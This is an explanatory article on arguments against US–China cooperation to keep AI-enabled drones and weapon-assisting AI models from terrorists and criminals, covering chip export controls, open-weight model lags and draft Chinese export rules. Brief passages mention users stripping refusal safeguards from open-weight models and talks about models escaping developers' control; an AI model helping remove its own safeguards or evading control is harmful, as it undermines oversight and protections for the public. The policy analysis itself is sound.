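# Skeptics of US–China cooperation on keeping AI weapons from non-state actors

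## What cooperation is proposed, and what its skeptics dispute

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading AI models, and each government regards the other as its main rival in AI. Some analysts and officials in both countries argue that, despite this rivalry, the two governments should work together to keep AI-enabled weapons, and AI models that help people make weapons, away from non-state actors. A non-state actor is a person or group that acts without a government's authority, such as a terrorist network, a criminal gang or a lone attacker.

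The idea entered official diplomacy in May 2026, when the Trump administration announced talks with China on the subject. Its skeptics include a US senator, former officials and research institutes. Some expect the talks to do harm, while others want the two governments to talk but doubt they will achieve much.

### The two meanings of "AI weapons"

The phrase "AI weapons" covers two things. The first is an AI-enabled weapon, which uses AI to navigate, find or strike targets. For a non-state actor, this would usually be a small drone that can complete an attack without a pilot. The second is an AI model, of the kind people use to write code or answer questions, when someone uses it to prepare a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The model supplies skill or labor that the attacker lacked, but it is not itself a weapon.

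In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls that gain "malicious uplift" and gives examples of both kinds. In a cyberattack, hundreds or thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could simultaneously search a bank or a power company for weaknesses and write code to exploit them. Biology worries Chan most. A model without adequate safeguards could guide a non-expert through obtaining materials and producing a harmful biological agent, and specialized design tools could help a group make a pathogen more transmissible or more lethal. AI might also help with dispersal, which would otherwise be a major bottleneck. Chan also lists deepfakes, phishing, the use of AI to pick targets and rehearse attacks, and finally drones.

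Both kinds have civilian as well as military uses, so neither government can simply ban them. But a government would have to step in at different points for each. A company that runs a model on its own servers can make it refuse certain requests and can close a user's account. Someone who has bought a commercial drone and loaded it with targeting software needs no further permission. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, is closer to the drone in this respect.

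### What Chan proposes

Chan's essay came out of a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, a series of unofficial talks between experts and former officials. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have convened the talks since October 2019. Members of both delegations wrote replies to Chan.

The proposal has three parts. The two countries would agree on safety guidelines for releasing AI models, with limits on what a model may output on cyber, chemical and biological matters and a shared understanding of which uses are high-risk. They would also tell each other about people who have tried to misuse models: what they attempted, examples of their prompts, patterns in their behavior and possibly who they were. Finally, they would set up official and unofficial emergency channels. Chan is concerned that a group could attack one country and disguise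 the attack as the other's work. A direct line would let the two governments clarify the source before the crisis escalated. The guidelines would do nothing about drones, and only the emergency line would be of obvious use after a drone attack.

The case for common guidelines depends on what Chan calls safety arbitrage, in which malicious users choose whichever country's AI systems have the weakest safeguards. Suppose every American company trains its models to refuse help with nerve agents, but one capable Chinese model still gives it. An attacker can use the Chinese model, and the American safeguards then don't protect anyone from that attacker, even Americans. The same holds in reverse. So long as attackers can switch freely, the safety of both countries depends on the most permissive capable model in either, and neither government can fix that alone. American and Chinese laboratories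 produce the vast majority of the top models, so by Chan's reasoning a shared standard would remove most of the choice.

This is a good argument for common guidelines, but they would have to achieve a lot. *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview of Chan by Ryan Hass, who directs the Brookings China center, set out a more modest version ahead of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Chan said that the guidelines would be nonbinding, that information sharing would be limited, and that none of it would require broad trust or strategic alignment. Governments can sign nonbinding guidelines more easily, but these narrow the gap between the two countries' models only if companies on both sides follow them, and an attacker needs just one capable model from a company that doesn't.

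Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant in the dialogue, extends the arbitrage argument, reasoning that attackers who look for the least regulated system will not limit their search to two countries. Zheng compares AI with nuclear non-proliferation, which restrained non-state actors indirectly. Governments tightly controlled the critical materials, accepted responsibility for companies and individuals on their own territory, and agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI is cheap, commercial and easy to copy, so governments have much less material to control. Zheng therefore calls cooperation between the two countries necessary "but far from sufficient", and wants them to take any bilateral red lines to regional forums and the United Nations.

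Qi Haotian, another Chinese participant, supports Chan with conditions. Qi says cooperation should begin with small steps, such as parallel safety practices and technical exchanges, and should not impose "broad limitations on capability diffusion", which Qi thinks would hold back poorer countries. The second condition is hard to reconcile with withholding dangerous tools, at least where the tool is a general-purpose model that anyone can download.

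Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, who wrote the American reply, is more doubtful. He thinks Chan's measures make sense but questions whether they would be enough. Laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make traditional arms control easier, and governments still have no working system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon expects such efforts to succeed only if the major powers act with shared purpose, and he closes by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for living together. Safeguards against terrorists may take a long time if they depend on that degree of agreement.

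### The four premises and who disputes them

The case for cooperation relies on four premises:

- Priority: both governments care enough about the threat to act on it despite their rivalry.
- Control: the two governments can withhold the tools from non-state actors.
- Compliance: each government will keep its word and can check the other.
- Extension: success against non-state actors leads to wider cooperation on military AI.

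The checking in the third premise is what arms-control specialists call verification, which means finding out whether the other party is keeping an agreement. The agreement does not work if priority, control or compliance fails, but it could still stop an attack without extension, even if it never led to anything on military AI. Chan claims little for extension, and told Hass that neither side was likely to accept binding limits on its own military AI at this stage.

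Chris McGuire, a former US official who works on chip export controls (US rules restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them), disputes priority. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, focus most on control. Senator Richard Blumenthal and the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute best known for its work on nuclear deterrence, doubt compliance. Gregory Allen, who has studied Chinese military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, doubts extension. These are each skeptic's main objection, and several have others.

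Scharre, Allen and O'Hanlon favor dialogue and doubt only how much it would achieve. Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat, comes closest to rejecting talks. He told Semafor in May 2026 that there was "always the possibility" of a channel but that he saw no path to one, that China might not be a trustworthy partner, and that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. McGuire, R Street and the National Institute mainly question the value of an agreement, so a person could accept all their objections and still want an emergency line.

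Senators' positions do not follow party lines. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, told Semafor that he was open to talks but needed details. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, backed the administration's plan because both countries would face threats from the technology.

Chinese supporters of dialogue also have reservations, some of them similar to those of American skeptics. In May 2026, the newsletter aisafetychina collected several in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua names the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors as a shared danger, but called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrow technical exchanges. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not let the United States bring it into risk-assessment or compliance frameworks designed only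 by Americans, and warned against using AI security as a pretext for restricting open-source models. American officials trying to persuade Beijing to restrict open-weight releases would meet that objection early.

### The Trump administration's record, 2025–2026

In its first year, the second Trump administration showed little interest in AI safety talks with anyone. In February 2025 it declined to sign a joint declaration that China signed at the AI summit in Paris. That July, Trump spoke at a Washington event named "Winning the AI Race". US and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in 2024, and later that year their presidents agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. According to aisafetychina, the two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks until the spring of 2026.

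The first opening came in October 2025, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea. Zheng writes that the meeting produced an explicit call for more cooperation on AI, and sees this as renewed political support for an official dialogue. No such dialogue followed that year.

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury officials said publicly that the two presidents would discuss threats from non-state actors. After the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described coming talks on "AI protocols" as one of the trip's three most important achievements. He told CNBC that the talks were meant to agree on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", and he expected them to start within four to eight weeks. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, but aisafetychina noted that the ministry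 gave no details of its scope, so at the outset only the American side had described the talks as focused on non-state actors.

The talks started late, and on 19 September Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had signed nothing since May. The next day Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington, and discussed AI together with trade, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). By then Bessent was describing the subject differently. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), a Chinese-language report on his remarks, the two sides are planning a hotline and seeking common ground on major AI risks. The risk it names is runaway AI agents.

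Trump and Xi approved the plan at the White House on 24 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). The two countries established an SI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due "by November 2026", and agreed to set up a channel for SI incidents. The quoted passage does not mention non-state actors. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the Chinese statement, which also covered military crisis communications, was one page long and gave little detail. Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

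A Chinese preview of the November round had a similar focus. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published it after speaking to someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. The preview, republished by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists three likely topics: defining what counts as a major risk, settling which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and giving China and other countries a fuller part in AI governance. The incidents it describes are models that escape or slip out of their developers' control. It mentions deepfakes in passing but does not mention terrorists or criminals.

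Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said it would cover ways of testing advanced models before release, ways of keeping human judgment in command, and the direct channel for serious incidents. He also said that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The Reuters report of the speech, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), does not mention non-state actors. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

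The November round took place if it includes the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Korean news agency Yonhap had taken the fact sheet's "next exchange" to mean that meeting. There is no public report of a separate session between AI officials that month, or of a cancellation. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the round only as scheduled for November.

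The known result of the Shenzhen talks is an understanding on military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Reuters reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), published by AsiaOne. His account is one official's summary of a conversation. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

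Between May and November, the main focus of the agenda shifted from non-state actors to incidents involving the models themselves, and then to human oversight. Non-state actors may still be part of the agenda. Tests before release could well include tests for help with biological or cyber attacks, and governments could use an incident channel during the kind of disguised attack that worries Chan. Compared with Chan's three proposals, the official talks have produced an emergency line in principle and a plan to compare testing methods, which is some way short of common guidelines. Public accounts contain nothing on sharing information about threat actors, the measure aimed most directly at terrorists and criminals.

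Bessent raised misuse again in the November interview, saying that Chinese AI models he called "dangerous" were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defense was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

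## Whether rivalry and chip export controls outweigh the shared interest

Skeptics accept that an AI-assisted biological attack could devastate both countries. They disagree with supporters of cooperation about how much either government would give up to prevent one while competing with the other over AI.

### McGuire's argument

McGuire makes the most detailed case against the priority premise in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026. McGuire led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

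McGuire grants that both countries could face catastrophe if a non-state actor used a model to develop a biological weapon, and he thinks they will eventually have to cooperate to prevent it. But he argues that Beijing's priorities in AI come mainly from its fear of falling further behind the United States, and much less from concern about misuse by non-state actors. He puts China eight months behind and says its leaders believe they can close the gap. Narrowing it would make China more able to threaten the United States with its own AI and would win Chinese companies more of the world market. As evidence that Beijing puts catching up first, he cites the smuggling of American chips and "distillation attacks", in which a developer copies a rival model's abilities by training on its answers. He adds that China used the 2024 Geneva talks to complain about chip controls.

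McGuire concludes that Beijing will refuse any safety measure that slows it down, as long as it thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. He sees three ways to change that. Washington could loosen the chip export controls, let China catch up and hope it behaves well. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Chinese leaders into cooperating. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", closing every loophole in the controls while holding talks only on safety.

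He prefers the last, and estimates that much tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He reasons that a China that far behind would see American AI as a serious danger and would welcome a deal that put even modest limits on American AI. China would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect superior American models to catch it cheating.

### How large the gap is

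The eight-month figure is plausible, though measures of the gap vary. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. It can't be converted into months, and a near-tie on everyday questions could hide a larger difference in hacking or biology. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind", which is close to McGuire's view. McGuire shows no calculation for the forecast of 18 to 24 months.

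McGuire also writes that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026. That figure covers only production, and Chinese companies use much more computing power than China produces. The Fudan article reports that Chinese-made chips accounted for just over 41 percent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025, so most came from abroad. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news summary of its findings. If this estimate is roughly right, the 2 percent figure badly understates the computing power available to Chinese laboratories. The estimate would also support McGuire's complaint about loopholes.

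### What the chip controls restrict

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of AI chips above set performance limits and the equipment and expertise needed to make them. Before then, equipment makers could help Chinese factories plan, install and repair advanced production lines. Industry sources quoted in Allen's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, said some equipment makers also did contract research on advanced chipmaking with Chinese clients.

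The export controls aim to limit Chinese companies' ability to obtain computing power for frontier AI, civilian as well as military, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. So Washington is asking Beijing to help keep dangerous AI from terrorists, even though Beijing is the main government from which it withholds advanced AI.

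In 2026 an American company withheld an AI model from Chinese institutions, too. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, trace the push for new talks to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. Instead of releasing the model publicly, Anthropic gave selected organizations access so that they could strengthen their defenses. It included no Chinese institutions, and its chief executive turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. China therefore had to prepare for the kind of attack that alarmed American officials without the model that American companies were using to prepare.

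Allen calls the effort to deny China advanced chips, and the means to make them, "the most strategically significant move" Washington has made in the AI race. Allen thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been built in China without the ban on chip exports. Chinese executives have described a shortage of computing power. In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, said the problem was the chip bans and had never been money. In May 2025 a vice-president at Tencent's cloud business called limited computing resources the most severe problem.

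In his testimony, Allen is more cautious about the long-term effects of controls. China made rapid progress in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States applied no export controls, so he rejects any simple rule that controls speed up or slow down Chinese industry. He does think they made Beijing more determined to stop depending on American suppliers. But in 2019, before any significant controls applied to it, the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to remove American technology. Allen thinks no change in US policy would now persuade China to abandon its effort to do without American suppliers.

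### The Trump administration's chip decisions

The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the limits on exports to China, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license advanced chips worldwide and control the export of some models' trained parameters.

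In January 2026 the US government went further and approved limited exports of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Under the terms the Fudan authors describe, the government would receive a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing. By the May summit, the Commerce Department had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Yet on 14 July Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*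 (2026).

Trump said in May that China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan authors accept that Beijing was holding back but put much of the blame on the American terms, which raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. Either explanation complicates McGuire's account, because Beijing would probably have taken more of the chips on offer if access to them were what it most wanted. Chinese companies plainly want the computing power, since they buy, rent and, according to US officials, smuggle it, but their government seems less willing to depend on a supplier that can cut it off. Beijing still puts the race first, as McGuire says, but chips may give Washington less leverage over it than he assumes.

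A skeptic who doubts that Beijing puts the threat from non-state actors first could also doubt that Washington does, given the H200 decision. The administration gave up some of the American lead for a share of the revenue, and the reported terms dealt with money and inspection but included no commitment on AI safety.

Policy tightened again in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, the renting of computing power in data centers outside China. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments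 of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It imposes much of the ban on remote rental that McGuire had called for.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, so one department is now running both parts of the policy that McGuire recommended.

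### Whether to link chips and safety

Proposals that address both chips and safety differ on whether export controls are a condition of cooperation, an obstacle to it, or something to trade for it. The news site Domino Theory collected several of these proposals in May 2026.

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, also wants tighter controls but gives a different reason from McGuire's. In a policy memo, it argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time on safety. Both governments might also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. McGuire wants a large lead mainly because it would give Washington bargaining power, whereas Anthropic's argument would hold even if China never agreed to anything. Bessent made a version of the bargaining argument when he told CNBC that the two countries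 would not be having the same discussions if China had as large a lead as the United States did.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objected that Anthropic had not explained how deeper safety talks would survive the diplomatic damage from harsher controls. He wrote that a strategy that presents Chinese progress as a product of theft and loopholes would make technical dialogue "harder, not easier". Some Chinese writing supports his objection. The Fudan authors call the chip issue the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks, and a government that sees the controls as such a test might well respond to new ones by withholding cooperation on safety.

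The events of November were a partial test. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described an hour-long meeting that was warm but did not resolve the chip dispute. Bessent said the two presidents agreed there on human involvement in military decisions. As MacCarthy (2026) had predicted a week earlier in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, tighter controls evidently did not end the dialogue. But the talks had required little of China by then. Triolo's objection concerned the technical exchanges, which can stall even when a leaders' meeting goes well, and there is little public evidence about them yet.

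The administration itself may also have seen a trade-off. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the controls "an act of aggression" that failed to stop China from building powerful AI, and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact. This would give Beijing something in return for cooperating. But China could keep the chips after it stopped honoring the pact, though Washington could refuse to sell it more. The H200 episode also suggests that Beijing would not concede much for chips that come with American conditions, and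 Allen's testimony implies that it would go on replacing American suppliers whatever it was offered.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that Washington should refuse a "chips for safety" trade, as it did in 2024, and that a grand bargain ending the competition is neither realistic nor desirable. Singer still supports talks on how to test models for extreme risks, because China has begun to take those risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said their results resembled his company's. This is some evidence against McGuire's ranking, although a laboratory's research does not show what the Chinese leadership would give up.

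MacCarthy and Schonander also want chips kept out of the talks, and the two governments have so far done roughly that. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded from the governments' September discussion of AI. McGuire wants the same separation, so he is closer to the supporters of cooperation on how to conduct the talks than his phrase "maximum pressure" suggests, though he disagrees with them about what should happen outside the talks.

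Maximum pressure would also delay the risk from non-state actors without removing it. If the controls did stretch the gap to two years, Chinese developers would reach today's American capabilities in two years instead of eight months, and if they published the models, anyone could download them. Hospitals, banks and software companies could use the delay to improve their defenses, but Washington would still need Chinese restraint at the end of it. McGuire expects a weaker China to offer that restraint in return for limits on American AI, so Washington would have to accept limits on the lead it had worked to build. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails in September does not suggest that it would.

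### What cooperation would cost each side

Even if McGuire is right about Beijing's priorities, the conclusion may not follow. Governments often act on second and third priorities when doing so requires little sacrifice. A threat has to come first only if dealing with it means giving up something that would otherwise come first, so whether Beijing's ranking rules out cooperation has to be judged separately for each measure.

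An emergency line barely affects either country's position in the AI race, and the two governments agreed to set one up in September without an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to prompt them. Comparing ways of testing models also gives away fairly little, provided each side protects its secrets. Singer would have them discuss how to organize red teams, whose members try to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts that extract sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into models. Sharing information about attackers is riskier because it can expose intelligence sources and customers' data. Stanciuc cites a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that American officials planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information, though nothing public has come of it.

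Restricting open-weight models would hurt both governments' strategic interests. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open, and that China chose this approach to spread them through its own and other countries' technology. They expect Beijing to share Cai Cuihong's suspicion that any such restriction would use safety as a pretext. Washington also values open models, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised their "geostrategic value". McGuire's argument is strongest here, and it applies to both governments. Restricting open models would also do the most to reduce safety arbitrage, since nobody can recall one once attackers have downloaded it.

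MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the two countries act without a bargain, so that neither has to give up ground in the AI race. They adopt Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment's idea of "parallel" action, in which the two sides compare risks and remedies, and each then does what it judges to be in its own interest. Their model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which neither country made conditional on the other's restraint. This approach requires very little trust and could spread good testing methods quickly. But a government that considers only its own interest will give too little weight to harm abroad. Beijing has good reason to restrain a Chinese model that could help someone attack Shanghai, and less reason if the likely target is Chicago. Washington likewise has less reason to restrain an American model if the likely target is in China. For either to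 do more, at least one government would have to give up ground in the race mainly for the other's benefit.

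## Whether two governments can withhold drones and AI models, and check each other

Even if both governments gave terrorists and criminals their full attention, they would still need ways to keep drones and AI models from them and to check each other's compliance. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre explain why both are difficult. They compare AI with electricity because it has countless civilian uses and private companies do most of the development. They think a regime to "bottle up" AI and reduce its spread is unlikely to succeed, and that any regulation would need the agreement of many actors. They write about armies, and believe states could still limit particular military uses if each could verify what the other did. Non-state actors are a harder case because they don't sign agreements or let inspectors in.

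### Why software is hard to inspect

Inspectors can count missiles, and a government that wants more after the inspection has to build them. But a permitted AI weapon may differ from a forbidden one only in its software. A drone that picks its own targets can look the same as one that doesn't, and the owner of a permitted drone can install the forbidden software after the inspectors leave.

Nuclear inspectors could often rely on physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, give this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) and say AI has no comparable measurement. Researchers are learning to read the internal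 workings of AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest four partial remedies:

- Intrusive inspection: devices on each weapon could report every later change to its software, or manufacturers could fix the permitted code permanently in a chip. A routine update on the eve of a conflict might then look like cheating.
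- Limits on physical features: governments could restrict size, weight or payload, which are easy to see and slow to change, and ignore the software.
- Rules on observable behavior: they could agree, for example, on how an autonomous warship acts near other vessels. But an update can change behavior too, and no outsider can watch an AI system that advises on nuclear command.
- Control of computing hardware: chips are physical objects, and few factories can make the best ones.

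Inspection, physical limits and rules on behavior would help one government check another's armed forces. Only hardware controls would directly restrict a non-state actor, but they don't cover drones, which run on ordinary chips.

### Small drones

If the two governments banned small drones that find and attack people without a pilot but allowed piloted armed drones, neither could check the other's compliance by looking at the drones, because the software isn't visible. Lamberth and Scharre propose banning all armed small drones, whatever software they carry. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, not only the nuclear-armed ones.

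A government could check that ban much more easily, but the ban would restrict armies rather than terrorist groups. A terrorist group can buy an ordinary camera drone, which is not yet a weapon that either government could ban, and attach an explosive once the drone is outside both governments' control.

In 2016 and 2017 the Islamic State flew commercial quadcopters over Iraq and Syria, to film its enemies and later to drop small munitions on them. General Raymond Thomas, who then led US Special Operations Command, said about 70 drones were in the air in one 24-hour period during the battle for Mosul. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, programmed its drones not to fly over much of Iraq and Syria, but users could get around the limit with altered software.

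The practice then spread to groups with little else in common. Mexico's army counted 5 drone attacks with explosives by criminal groups in 2020 and about 260 in roughly the first eight months of 2023. In August 2025 an armed group in Colombia used a drone against a police helicopter, and at least a dozen officers died. People flew nearly all of these drones by remote control, so these cases are stronger evidence about the spread of drones than about the spread of AI-enabled weapons. But adding AI to a drone mostly takes software, which a group can copy.

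China has more influence over drones than over most dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Industry estimates commonly put the world market share of one Chinese company, DJI, at about 70 percent. In September 2023 Beijing began to require export licenses for some drones and for certain engines, sensors and radio equipment. It also banned exporters from selling any civilian drone they knew was intended for terrorism or military use. The controls made parts scarcer and more expensive for Ukrainian manufacturers, but Ukraine and Russia have both kept building very large numbers of drones, mostly from Chinese components. Intermediaries who can supply two armies at war can also supply a group that needs a dozen drones, and exporters rarely know who the final user will be.

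China and the United States are both restricting the drone trade, but their restrictions are mainly aimed at each other. In June 2026 China put ten American entities on its export control list, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). They included Teal Drones, which makes small drones for the US Army, and China's stated reasons included its non-proliferation obligations. On 5 August China tightened controls on exports of drone-related goods to the United States. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese export-control center, describes this as retaliation, partly for American restrictions on foreign-made drones.

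### Why chips limit training more than use

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks. A government that controls those chips can largely decide who trains such a model, and Lamberth and Scharre note that the control works even if a few chips are smuggled, because a few are not enough. But running a finished model takes far less computing power, and users can adapt it to a new purpose without repeating the original training. Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed to match an existing result. On one standard image-recognition test, that amount halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021.

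Chip controls can therefore stop a terrorist group from training a frontier model, which it would be unlikely to attempt, but they cannot stop it from running one that others have published. Lamberth and Scharre accept this and suggest that chip controls may need to be matched by export controls on models trained with more than some threshold of computing power.

China's open models have spread widely, as Luong (2026) shows in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. By March 2026, developers had posted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Users can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out, so a developer can't ensure that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will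 keep refusing them.

How long a dangerous ability stays out of attackers' reach therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which companies run on their own servers. In 2023, Lamberth and Scharre reported that open equivalents of two well-known OpenAI models had taken 14 and 15 months to appear. The lag is now shorter. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its overall capability index. For cyber skills, an October 2026 data insight on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. Semafor reported in August that Britain's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months in cyber.

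Other tests show a larger gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. An undated comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar tasks. In July the gap briefly seemed to have almost closed, when Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which its Chinese developer Moonshot planned to release openly, had beaten one of Anthropic's leading models in a popular ranking. But Epoch AI's October figure suggests that a gap of about half a year remained, at least in cyber.

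### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls that cover AI models but would not restrict most open releases. That month, news of new controls led some foreign users to fear that Beijing was about to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models.

The draft adds 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities.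 Yuyuan Tantian, the state-linked account that previewed the November talks, gives some of the numerical thresholds in a 22 October article on Wallstreetcn. They include 10²⁶ calculations, two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and a place among the world's ten most capable models. This is close to what Lamberth and Scharre had in mind.

The exemptions are wide, however. The controls would not apply to technology that is already public, or to people abroad who use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. The ministries also propose automatic licenses for eligible open-source releases, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). NDTV reports that Alibaba has announced a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and plans to publish its weights. The model would exceed the size threshold, but Alibaba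 could presumably still publish it under an automatic license. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered under interim rules that took effect immediately, and had released models openly within a week. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports the same clearance in English.

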